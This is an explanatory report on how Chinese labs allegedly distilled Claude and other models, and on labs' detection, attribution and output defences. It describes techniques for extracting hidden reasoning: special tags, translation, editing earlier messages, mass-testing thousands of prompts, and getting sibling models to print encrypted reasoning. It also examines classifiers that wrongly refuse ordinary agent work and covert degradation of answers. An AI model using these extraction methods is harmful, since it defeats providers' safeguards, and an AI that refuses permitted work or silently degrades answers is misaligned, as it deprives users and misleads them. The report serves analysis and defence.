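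The new classifier has blocked requests to put reasoning inside special tags, a method Alibaba used, and requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic had seen both tricks before, but copiers also look for ones it has not seen. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the great majority, but some worked, and the lab used those in a larger campaign. Such testing is easy to notice, because hardly any customer would ask for hidden reasoning in thousands of different ways. A provider that notices it early can learn which methods worked and block them before the main campaign.

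Catching accounts quickly also limits how much each one can extract. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, an average account would have completed only about 70 exchanges in two hours. If every account had been banned at that point, Alibaba would have needed more than 40,000 new accounts a day to keep up nearly 3 million daily exchanges, instead of a standing pool of about 3,500. It could have run more exchanges through each account in that time, but that would have made the accounts easier to spot. Anthropic has not said what share of accounts it catches this quickly.

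A classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning will miss copiers who want only answers, because their requests, such as one for working code, look ordinary. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded real customers' questions to Claude, then tried to recover the hidden reasoning behind its answers. The customers' questions also look ordinary, so Anthropic would have a better chance of catching the attempts to recover the reasoning.

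Labs can search past traffic only if they have kept it. Anthropic agrees not to store some business customers' prompts and answers. In the biology section of its September report, Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements as one way researchers tied to adversarial states avoid its controls. Anthropic doesn't mention such abuse in its distillation cases, but it would help copiers in the same way.

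### Sharing evidence between companies

Zhipu's cyber campaign shows why a single provider may miss distillation. Zhipu built hacking exercises from public lists of software vulnerabilities, collected solutions from another American lab's leading model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The other lab would have seen someone solving security exercises, as students often do, while Anthropic would have seen someone grading them. A company that saw both kinds of traffic could recognise much more easily that Zhipu was producing training data.

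The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their evidence. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. These are details that another company can look for in its own records, such as a proxy's IP address, an email domain or a fixed instruction. Account names are less useful because an operator can use a different one with each provider.

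SecureWorld points out that competing AI labs have no established way to share information on the scale the agencies want. The agencies don't say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. Indicators also go out of date when an operator changes proxies. And if one lab wrongly flagged a customer and passed on the details, several companies might cut that customer off at once.

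### Attributing a campaign to a company

A cluster shows that some accounts work together, but not who controls them. Proxy services make the controller harder to identify because they work for many clients. In February, Anthropic explained why it had named three labs. It traced requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic identified MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

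Anthropic has not said which metadata it used. If an account's username matched the one on a researcher's professional profile, that would be good evidence that the researcher had used the account. The match alone would not show that the employer had ordered a campaign, because engineers at Chinese labs also want Claude for everyday programming. The case against DeepSeek is stronger because the same traffic included grading tasks and requests for reasoning on a large scale, which one engineer would be unlikely to need for private use.

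Timing is weaker evidence. If a lab releases a model every three months, a campaign that ends on a random date has a one in three chance of ending in the month before a release. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that the operator was following Anthropic's releases closely, but any serious copier would do that. Confirmation from other companies is more valuable because it comes from separate records, but those companies may also compete with the accused labs. Anthropic doesn't say which attributions other companies confirmed.

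The September report attributes the later campaigns with the same high confidence but gives less explanation. Some of the evidence probably came from the requests themselves, since a lab that asks Claude for help with its internal systems reveals far more than it would by sending arithmetic problems. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. It also says Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival's model because they judged the safeguards weaker than those on Claude Fable.

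Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. An operator who loses one account can replace it, and may work out how it was detected. Waiting lets Anthropic find more of the network and ban the accounts together. Watching MiniMax's campaign while it was running also showed Anthropic how a lab moves from collecting data to launching a model. But the copier keeps collecting data while Anthropic watches, and at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, one week of watching would have let through about 20 million exchanges. Anthropic can limit this by blocking requests that its classifiers flag with high confidence while it investigates. Even a thorough investigation may miss some accounts, as Alibaba's move to a second pool showed.

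### What outsiders can check

People outside Anthropic can check model release dates and the names on public staff profiles, but not the metadata that supposedly matched those profiles or the prompts, payments and addresses that linked accounts. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and an internet address for the fake dating-app network, which other companies can search for in their records, but it gives no such indicators for the distillation campaigns. Publishing them would help copiers avoid detection, but an independent auditor could examine a sample in private.

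The advisory adds the authority of three government agencies, but parts of it may not be independent evidence. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model much as Anthropic had in February. (Paganini attributes the switch to Moonshot, apparently by mistake.) The agencies also cite companies' disclosures about large proxy networks. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers without OpenAI seeing any traffic, so this entry is either an error or based on another source.

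The agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed anything. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes a little further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged, but not directed, by Beijing. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. The denial was general, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether the accounts belonged to the companies that Anthropic named.

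OpenAI and Google have disclosed much less about particular campaigns than Anthropic has. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese companies, so the accusations have some support from separate records. But the published figures don't show which lab detects distillation best. Anthropic's much larger totals could mean that copiers prefer Claude, that Anthropic searches harder, or that it is more willing to publish what it finds. Labs also can't count the campaigns they miss, so Anthropic's estimate that its recent defences have reduced the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99% may leave out harvesting it hasn't detected.

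### Mixed traffic and bought transcripts

Proxy services weaken the evidence by mixing copiers' requests with everyone else's. Suppose a service runs 3,000 accounts, and each sends 500 requests a day, including 25 from the same copier. Only 5% of each account's traffic is distillation. The rest is a normal variety of questions from programmers and students, so a test that scores whole accounts will probably flag none of them. But the copier's requests total 75,000 a day, and if they follow a template, a lab can still find them by comparing prompts across accounts. That comparison may also fail if the copier rewrites each prompt or uses real customers' questions.

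The lab can still recognise the proxy service from its payment cards, addresses and registrations, and ban it for reselling access. The ban would stop the copier's requests for a while, but the lab might never learn that one customer was distilling. It would also cut off the service's other customers, most of whom were not training a model.

Distillation from bought transcripts leaves even fewer traces in a lab's traffic. The conversations that SenseTime allegedly bought had no common template and would not be expected to concentrate on one skill, and SenseTime's name would not appear in the metadata. Anthropic could detect the businesses that recorded the conversations only if they also visibly broke its rules, such as by reselling access. A legitimate app that quietly sold its logs might look like any other customer.

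Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. His argument is most plausible for labs that have to send millions of their own requests. A lab that can buy other people's conversations depends less on evading detection, and better detection could make those conversations more valuable.

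## How often are innocent users flagged?

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its distillation classifiers below 0.1%. Even so, half or more of the requests they flag could be innocent, because ordinary requests may vastly outnumber distillation requests. The errors also fall unevenly, so a few customers whose work resembles distillation could be wrongly flagged every day, while most may never notice an error.

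### Who resembles a distiller?

Someone who runs a benchmark sends a model thousands of questions on one subject, asks it to show its working, and compares each reply with a known answer, as the script in the example about the pens did. The evaluator wants a score, but the requests can be identical to those of someone collecting the text to train a copy of the model.

Companies that make synthetic data, such as the business building a spam filter in the previous section, resemble distillers even more closely because they collect outputs to train models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, but nothing in a prompt shows whether the sender has permission.

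Developers of agents, programs that use a model and tools to do long tasks, often ask the model to think in a scratchpad before it acts, or to fill in a "reasoning" field that their software can log. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, such prompts are common causes of a refusal for "reasoning extraction". The wording may be in a tool description, where a developer might not think to look.

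Agent software may also replace the oldest messages in a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long. Copiers edit earlier messages too, to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning, and Anthropic now rejects both kinds of edit on its newest models. Developers can switch to Anthropic's own summarising tool or have the API discard the affected reasoning, though discarding it can make Claude use many more tokens. OpenAI's API discards it automatically, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). False-positive rates don't include the work these rules cause, because the rules apply whether or not anyone suspects the developer.

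Safety researchers who study how models reason, and some ordinary customers, want the same reasoning text that copiers want. O'Shei argues that the first sign that an agent has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning, and that hiding the reasoning lets a bad process run for longer. Anthropic offers summaries of Claude's reasoning instead. Those may be enough to debug an agent, but a researcher can't tell from a summary alone whether it is accurate.

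University groups can already look like a coordinated network because they share addresses or accounts. They can also lose hidden reasoning when they share their work. Some recent Claude models can use a piece of hidden reasoning only in the account that created it, so colleagues who pass a saved conversation between unlinked accounts lose that reasoning, just as someone trying to copy the model would.

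Users in unsupported countries are a different case because many of them do break the rules. Anthropic is right to ban a reseller's account under its terms, but wrong to label a programmer a distiller if they only used the account to fix bugs. If a copier also used the account, the label is accurate for the account but not for most of its users.

### What does an error rate of 0.1% mean?

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) attributes the 0.1% figure to Anthropic's October post on its defences, but does not explain what the figure is a percentage of. Anthropic's guide for developers refers only to "low volumes of false positives".

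A false-positive rate normally means the share of innocent requests that a classifier flags. Suppose Anthropic uses the term this way, the rate is exactly 0.1%, and the classifier catches 90% of distillation requests. (The 90% is an assumption. Anthropic's estimate that its defences cut harvesting by 90 to 99% is not a detection rate.) If 1 in 1,000 requests is for distillation, a million requests include 1,000 for distillation and 999,000 innocent ones. The classifier correctly flags 900 requests and wrongly flags 999, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

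The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of requests that really are distillation:

| Base rate | Distillation requests per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

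where $b$ is the base rate, $d$ is the share of distillation requests that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the false-positive rate.

Outsiders can't tell which row is most accurate, because Anthropic's reports give the number of exchanges from copiers but not from everyone else. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That would be about 1 in 100 exchanges if Anthropic handled 300 million a day, and about 1 in 1,000 if it handled 3 billion.

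Deterring copiers can make the remaining flags less reliable. If copiers responded to better defences by sending a tenth as many requests, and the base rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the share of correct flags would fall from 90% to 47%, even though the classifier was as accurate as before.

The 0.1% could also mean that one flag in a thousand is wrong. In the middle row, there would then be about one false flag for 900 correct ones, and the classifier would wrongly flag only about one innocent request in a million. That would be extraordinarily accurate for a program that judges free text, so the usual definition is more likely.

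A more serious doubt is whether Anthropic counts every innocent user it blocks as a mistake. It defines reasoning extraction as a request for Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. An agent developer's scratchpad prompt fits that definition even if the developer only wants to find bugs, so Anthropic might count the refusal as correct. Its guide warns that harmless work can trigger each of the other refusal categories, but gives no such warning for this one. If Anthropic does count this way, the number of innocent people it blocks could be much higher than the 0.1% figure suggests.

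OpenAI's published test measures how often its defenses miss an attack. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. A model that refused every request would score zero, so the test doesn't measure how many legitimate requests OpenAI blocks.

### From flagged requests to flagged accounts

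Losing an account can stop a company's work, which is much worse than having one request blocked. Suppose a lab banned every account after a single flag and wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent requests. A busy program can send 1,000 requests in an hour, and the chance that an innocent customer would be banned within that many is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

Labs therefore need a threshold number of flags. If each mistake were independent of the others, this would work very well. An innocent customer would have about a 0.4% chance of collecting five or more flags in 1,000 requests, and roughly a one in nine million chance of ten or more. A copier who sent 1,000 distillation requests would collect about 900 flags.

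But mistakes aren't independent, because a customer's software tends to send the same kind of request repeatedly. If 1,000 developers send 1,000 requests each and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the total, there are 1,000 false flags. They could be spread out, at about one per developer. Or one developer could get all 1,000 because their system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, contains a phrase that triggers the classifier each time. The published error rate would be the same in both cases, but in the second, no sensible threshold would spare that developer.

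A lab could count a thousand flags from one template as a single piece of evidence. But Alibaba allegedly added one fixed instruction to all its requests, so this rule would also help some copiers avoid detection. The lab needs other evidence, such as whether the account shares a payment card with hundreds of other accounts, or it can ask the customer what the software does.

Copiers can also stay under a threshold by abandoning an account after a few flags, which an innocent company with a contract and stored data can't easily do. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic imposes stricter limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and may ban them. The 0.1% figure describes the classifiers, so we can't use it to work out how many of the tens of thousands of accounts Anthropic has banned belonged to innocent people.

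### Who pays for a refusal?

Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything. The developer guide lists three categories: reasoning extraction, help with building competing AI models, and biology. The customer pays for the tokens in the prompt and gets an empty reply, and the request still counts towards their usage limit. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks at this stage, and it evidently makes more mistakes with those.

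Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Without the charge, a copier could test as many wordings as it liked for free, but even with it, testing is cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million input tokens, the lab that tried more than 12,000 extraction techniques would have paid about $120 if each prompt had 1,000 tokens and Anthropic had refused them all. The charge matters more to a lab that keeps sending blocked requests in bulk, because 3 million such requests a day would cost $30,000 a day. Operators who use stolen cards don't pay the charge themselves.

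The cost is trivial for an average customer, who loses one prompt in every thousand. It's higher for an agent developer with a scratchpad prompt. In a 200,000-token conversation, each refusal costs $2 at the same assumed price, before any discount for text the API has stored. Automatic retries incur that charge again and may trigger more flags. For some other categories of refusal, developers can have a different Claude model answer the request, but for reasoning extraction Anthropic recommends no substitute and tells developers to change the prompt.

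### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and Anthropic told the user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines all the subjects and includes correctly flagged requests, so it is not a false-positive rate.

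Most of the anger concerned another safeguard. Anthropic disclosed deep in a 319-page safety document that it would secretly make Fable less helpful to people developing frontier language models, for example when they designed AI chips or built software to train a large model. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations or use a slightly retrained version. The passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, explicitly contrasts this hidden safeguard with the visible one for distillation.

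Some coverage confused the two safeguards. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly degraded answers to suspected distillation requests. Both safeguards help enforce Anthropic's ban on building competing models, but a researcher who asks how to connect 10,000 chips isn't copying Claude's answers.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% or more of the answers they received. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

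*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way to a leading model for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

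None of these critics complained about the distillation classifier. Andrej Karpathy, who had announced a month earlier that he was joining Anthropic, called Fable's safeguards a little too trigger-happy, but he didn't single out distillation. Later problems also involved other filters. Anthropic admitted that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, and it accepted wrongly blocking some biology requests in order to prevent a catastrophe. Programmers who complain that Fable refuses ordinary work may therefore have triggered a filter unrelated to distillation.

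Anthropic apologised on 10 June, the day after the launch, and agreed to make Fable's hidden safeguard visible. Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, users would see a notice each time, and the API would give a reason. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which had let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that the change might bring more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

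Anthropic's treatment of suspected distillation became stricter after the dispute. At launch, someone who triggered that classifier still got an answer from Opus 4.8. Under the current rules for reasoning extraction, the same person may be charged without getting an answer.

### Should labs secretly alter answers?

Three months after Anthropic's apology, three US security agencies recommended in a September advisory that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This is much like the practice Anthropic had abandoned.

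The argument for secrecy is that copiers who are refused or banned know to change their wording or open new accounts. If they get subtly worse answers instead, they may not notice and may waste money training on them. An innocent user might also prefer a slightly worse answer to a ban. Anthropic's experience with Fable suggests that hidden measures can also be narrower, so they might affect fewer innocent people.

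The Next Web objects that every false positive means an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way to know. Someone who gets a refusal can rewrite the prompt, complain or use another company's model, but someone who gets a subtly altered answer may pass the error on to people who have never used the model. A programmer may put faulty code into a product, an evaluator may publish a score that is too low, and a safety researcher may mistake a weakness the developer added on purpose for one of the model's own.

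The low base rate of distillation strengthens this objection. In the example above, if 1 in 1,000 requests is distillation and the lab alters every flagged answer, more than half of the altered answers go to innocent users. The problem is worse if the lab alters every answer it sends to a suspicious proxy account. In the earlier example of a proxy service where 5% of each account's requests came from a copier, 95% of the altered answers would go to other people.

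The agencies' exception for legitimate researchers doesn't solve this, because a company can inform only those researchers if it knows who they are. If it could reliably tell them apart from copiers, it wouldn't be altering their answers by mistake. Copiers have a reason to pose as researchers, and Anthropic has already found fraudsters exploiting educational accounts and security research programmes. The exception also leaves out ordinary businesses.

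If a company is known to change answers secretly, even customers who never receive an altered answer have reason to worry, because they can't tell whether a bad reply is an ordinary mistake or a deliberate change. Willison made a similar complaint about Fable, and disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research.

A classifier's flag alone is therefore too weak a reason to secretly alter an answer. The case for doing so is stronger when a lab has tied thousands of accounts to one campaign and can separate the copier's requests from everyone else's. But the lab could ban those accounts instead, so secretly altering answers is worth the risk only if the copier doesn't notice for long enough to matter. The practice would be less troubling still if the lab could make answers less useful for training without making them less correct, which the next section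 examines.

### Identity checks, appeals and audits

An identity check is often a fairer response to weak evidence than a ban. An evaluator whose traffic looks suspicious can show a passport, name their employer and keep working. But the check doesn't show what customers do with the answers, so an employee of a Chinese lab may pass with genuine documents, as may people whom account sellers recruit. An innocent student without the right papers may fail. Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Extra checks on universities and start-ups put much of the burden on people who have good reasons to send unusual traffic.

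Someone in an unsupported country can't regain access by proving their identity, because an honest answer confirms that they aren't allowed to use the service. Appealing a distillation flag would at most change the reason for their ban.

Developers elsewhere can at least find out why Claude refused a request, because the API gives the category of the refusal. If a prompt triggers the reasoning-extraction filter, Anthropic tells developers to reword it and, if that fails, to contact support with the request ID. This works for a single blocked prompt but is less useful to someone whose whole account looks like part of a network, because the evidence may include other customers' payment details, and explaining it would help real copiers avoid detection. In both cases, the company reviews its own decision. Users can't appeal when an answer is altered without their knowledge.

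Radar Digital points out that Anthropic calculated its October results itself, so they are not independent measurements. An outsider could check fairly cheaply how often innocent requests are flagged. If a tester sent 3,000 varied, innocent requests and the classifiers flagged none of them, the tester could be about 95% confident that the rate for such requests was below 0.1%. The sample would have to include benchmark questions, scratchpad prompts and long agent sessions, because the people who send these are most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

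Only someone with access to Anthropic's records could measure what share of flags are correct or how many banned accounts belonged to innocent people. An auditor would need a random sample of flagged requests and bans, with enough account history to judge what each user was doing. The auditor would also have to decide whether flagging a harmless scratchpad prompt counts as a mistake. Anthropic has not published such an audit, and even a thorough one would miss the prompts that Anthropic has agreed not to store.

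## Can a model's answers be made less useful to copiers?

A lab that can't reliably tell copiers from customers can try to make its model's outputs less useful as training data. These output defences either withhold material, usually the model's reasoning, or alter the text so that a student model trained on it learns less. Both are difficult because whatever helps a customer follow an argument also helps a student model learn to produce one.

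### Encrypted and summarised reasoning

A model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning, so a lab that wants to hide the reasoning can't discard it. Anthropic's Claude API instead returns each stretch of reasoning as an encrypted block next to the visible answer. On the next turn, the customer's software sends back the whole conversation, including the instructions, the list of tools, the earlier messages and the encrypted blocks. Anthropic's servers decrypt the blocks, and Claude continues from where it stopped.

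Claude can read the decrypted text, so a copier doesn't have to break the encryption if it can get Claude to repeat that text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who tried this on OpenAI's models from early July 2026. They manipulated conversations to make the models reproduce their hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases.

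Models from the same company could also read each other's reasoning. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), researchers passed encrypted reasoning from a strong model to a cheaper one in the same family, which wrote it out word for word. Google had blocked this in Gemini before the paper's experiments. Anthropic now reportedly prevents older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

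When a model uses an outside tool, such as a search engine, it writes a short text for that tool, and a copier can try to get the model to put its reasoning there. O’Shei reports that OpenAI's classifiers now also scan these texts before they reach the customer. This is one of the defences behind the fall in successful extraction from 54.0% to 0.2% between two OpenAI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that both figures are averages over internal tests. An average can hide one technique that still works, which is what a copier who tests thousands of techniques is looking for. If OpenAI tried 100 techniques equally often and 99 always failed, the last could succeed one time in five and the average would still be 0.2%.

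Customers see only a model-written summary of the reasoning. Besides hindering copiers, the summary leaves out passwords and other private details that the reasoning can contain.

Labs have also restricted or removed other features. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers used to return the probabilities of individual tokens, but restricted them because they helped people extract models. Anthropic used to let developers write the opening words of Claude's reply, but removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both features had legitimate uses. For instance, token probabilities let researchers measure how confident a model is in its answer.

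### Preserved thinking

Anthropic uses the name "preserved thinking" for its rule against editing earlier messages. When a customer sends a conversation back, the API returns an error if the system prompt, the tools or any message before an encrypted block of reasoning has changed, unless the developer has told it to discard the block.

The rule protects only the text that comes before the reasoning. A copier can still add a new message afterwards and ask for the reasoning there, so Anthropic also needs the classifiers that look for such requests. How much protection a model has depends on the model and on the age of the account:

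| Model | Rejects edits from new accounts | Rejects edits from older accounts | Only the account that created the reasoning can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | no | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | yes | no | yes |

New accounts are those opened on or after 31 August 2026. Starting with them spared established customers but gave copiers a reason to keep or buy older accounts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 close that gap. The measure in the last column makes it harder for copiers to move transcripts they have already collected to a fresh account after a ban. Accounts in the same organisation count as one, so colleagues can usually still share their work.

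The rule makes more engineering work for developers of agents. It can break software that shortens old messages, inserts reminders into a conversation, or changes the model's tools halfway through. Anthropic has added its own way to change tools, which is still in beta. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to do anything, and some developers may save money, because the API can reuse a stored prompt more often when nobody has edited it.

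Safety researchers who need the original reasoning can't get it by updating their software. They can study open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible, but the findings may not hold for Claude. O'Shei also points out that customers pay for the reasoning tokens they aren't allowed to read.

### What fell by 90 to 99%?

In October, Anthropic announced that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence early. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a more exact description of what was reduced, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". At those rates, distillers would now get between 10,000 and 100,000 reasoning tokens for every million they used to get.

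Anthropic dates this progress to "recent months", and some of the defences were new. At the time, preserved thinking applied only to accounts less than six weeks old, and Anthropic had been charging for blocked requests for less than three weeks. Copiers had had little time to adapt. Several defences also took effect close together, so the total doesn't show how much each one achieved.

A count of reasoning tokens also leaves out other things copiers collect, such as finished code, grades, practice tasks and the summaries that Anthropic still provides. If a copier trained on summaries instead of the hidden reasoning, the count would fall sharply, but the student might be almost as good. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, the student trained on summaries scored about nine-tenths as high as the one trained on full reasoning, though it may have had some of that ability before the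 experiment.

The 90 to 99% figure is good evidence that copying Claude's exact reasoning has become harder, but it doesn't measure how much worse the copiers' models will be. That depends on what those models can learn from the material that remains.

### Antidistillation sampling

Altering the text is more ambitious, because it is meant to let customers read the model's reasoning while keeping copiers from benefiting from it. Yash Savani and colleagues proposed the best-known method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. It changes how the teacher model chooses each token.

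The method tilts the teacher's usual probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them. The lab doesn't know which student the copier will use, so it estimates the harm with a small model of its own, called the proxy:

1. The lab chooses a task that it doesn't want students to learn, such as mathematics, and works out which small change to the proxy's parameters would make it worse at that task.
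2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and applies that change.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the lab runs both versions of the proxy and compares the probabilities they give to every candidate.
4. It raises the probability of tokens that the worsened version prefers, lowers the probability of the others, and draws the next token from the result.

The comparison works because the relationship runs both ways. If making a model worse at mathematics makes a token more likely, then training the model to make that token more likely will, to a first approximation, make it worse at mathematics. The estimated harm from a token $x$ is

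$$h(x) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $p_{\text{proxy}}$ and $p_{\text{worse}}$ are the probabilities that the two versions of the proxy give to the token, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in step 1. At a temperature of 1, the teacher then draws its token from

$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto p_T(x)\, e^{\lambda h(x)}$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. If $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

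In the reply about the pens, the teacher might follow "twelve pens make" with "four" 60% of the time, "4" 30% of the time, and the wrong answer "three" 10% of the time. If $\lambda h$ is −0.5 for "four" and 0.5 for the other two, the new probabilities are about 36%, 48% and 16%. Most of the shift is between two correct ways of writing the number, which a customer would hardly notice. But the wrong answer has also become more likely, and a long piece of reasoning gives the model thousands of chances to make such a mistake.

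The lab therefore has to give up some of its own model's accuracy to damage the student. Libon and colleagues focused on settings in which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In that range, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. This is a far better trade-off than making the teacher's choices more random, but few customers would accept it. Javaheri and colleagues think a lab probably wouldn't deploy a defence that caused even a 10% drop. The lab could apply the defence only to suspected copiers, but then it would secretly give worse answers to every customer it had flagged by mistake.

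### Rewriting and shared randomness

Another approach is to let the teacher generate its text normally and change it afterwards. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) modify finished reasoning traces to make them less useful for training and to plant a watermark that could later help identify a copy. In principle, this avoids the main drawback of antidistillation sampling, because the teacher has already reached its answer when the rewriting begins. But Ma and colleagues, like most in the field, tested their method against a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answer.

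Labs have altered some outputs in practice. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed that the API silently added fake tools to the instructions in some sessions, according to Libon and colleagues. A student model trained on those sessions would presumably learn about tools that don't exist.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hinder copiers without making any single answer worse. A model's choice of tokens depends on random numbers, and a provider normally generates new ones for each request. If two people send the same prompt and the provider uses the same random numbers for both, they get the same reply. The method chooses the random numbers based on the subject of the request and how often that account has already asked about it. Someone with one account still gets new random numbers every time and sees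 nothing unusual. But a copier who asks the same question for the first time from 50 accounts gets the same reply 50 times.

This matters because a student learns more from varied examples. Suppose a copier has $K$ accounts, each of which makes $T$ requests. In ordinary circumstances, the gap between a student's error on its training examples and its error on new ones shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

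In the simplest version of the new method, which ignores the content of the requests, it shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

so that extra accounts add nothing. With 50 accounts, the bound on the gap would be about seven times as large, since $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. In the realistic version, the loss also depends on how many different kinds of question the copied task contains. Diao and colleagues tested that version with a large Qwen model as the teacher and three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The students did worse at mathematics and coding than students trained on ordinary samples.

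The method has an advantage over hidden changes to the wording, because rephrasing the text can't restore variety that the copier never collected. It would also reach transcripts bought from real customers, since every account is subject to the same rule. But it only takes away repeated samples on similar subjects, and those customers ask about very different things, as a well-organised copier might too. Kim and Rush's translation models also learned well from a single output per sentence. The method would affect some honest users as well. A company that runs a benchmark several times through different accounts, to see how much the score varies, would get misleadingly similar results.

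### Tests against simple copiers

The most basic test of an output defence is whether a student trained on defended outputs does worse than one trained on the originals. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) ran this test on nine versions of four simple defences. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model from the same family. Jiang had the teacher answer 10,000 prompts, applied each defence to the answers, trained a student on each set and tested it on mathematics, coding and conversation.

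Almost nothing worked. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, the student scored between 93% and 103% of what it scored without a defence:

- **Paraphrasing.** Another model reworded every answer. With the most aggressive rewording, the student solved 69.4% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than the 67.8% it solved without any defence.
- **Wrong answers.** Jiang replaced up to 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. At 30%, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its coding score rose a little, to 93.9%.
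- **Shorter answers.** Cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens had little effect.
- **No working.** Removing the working from the answers reduced the student's mathematics score to 31.4%. Its coding didn't suffer, probably because a finished program already contains most of what a student needs to learn.

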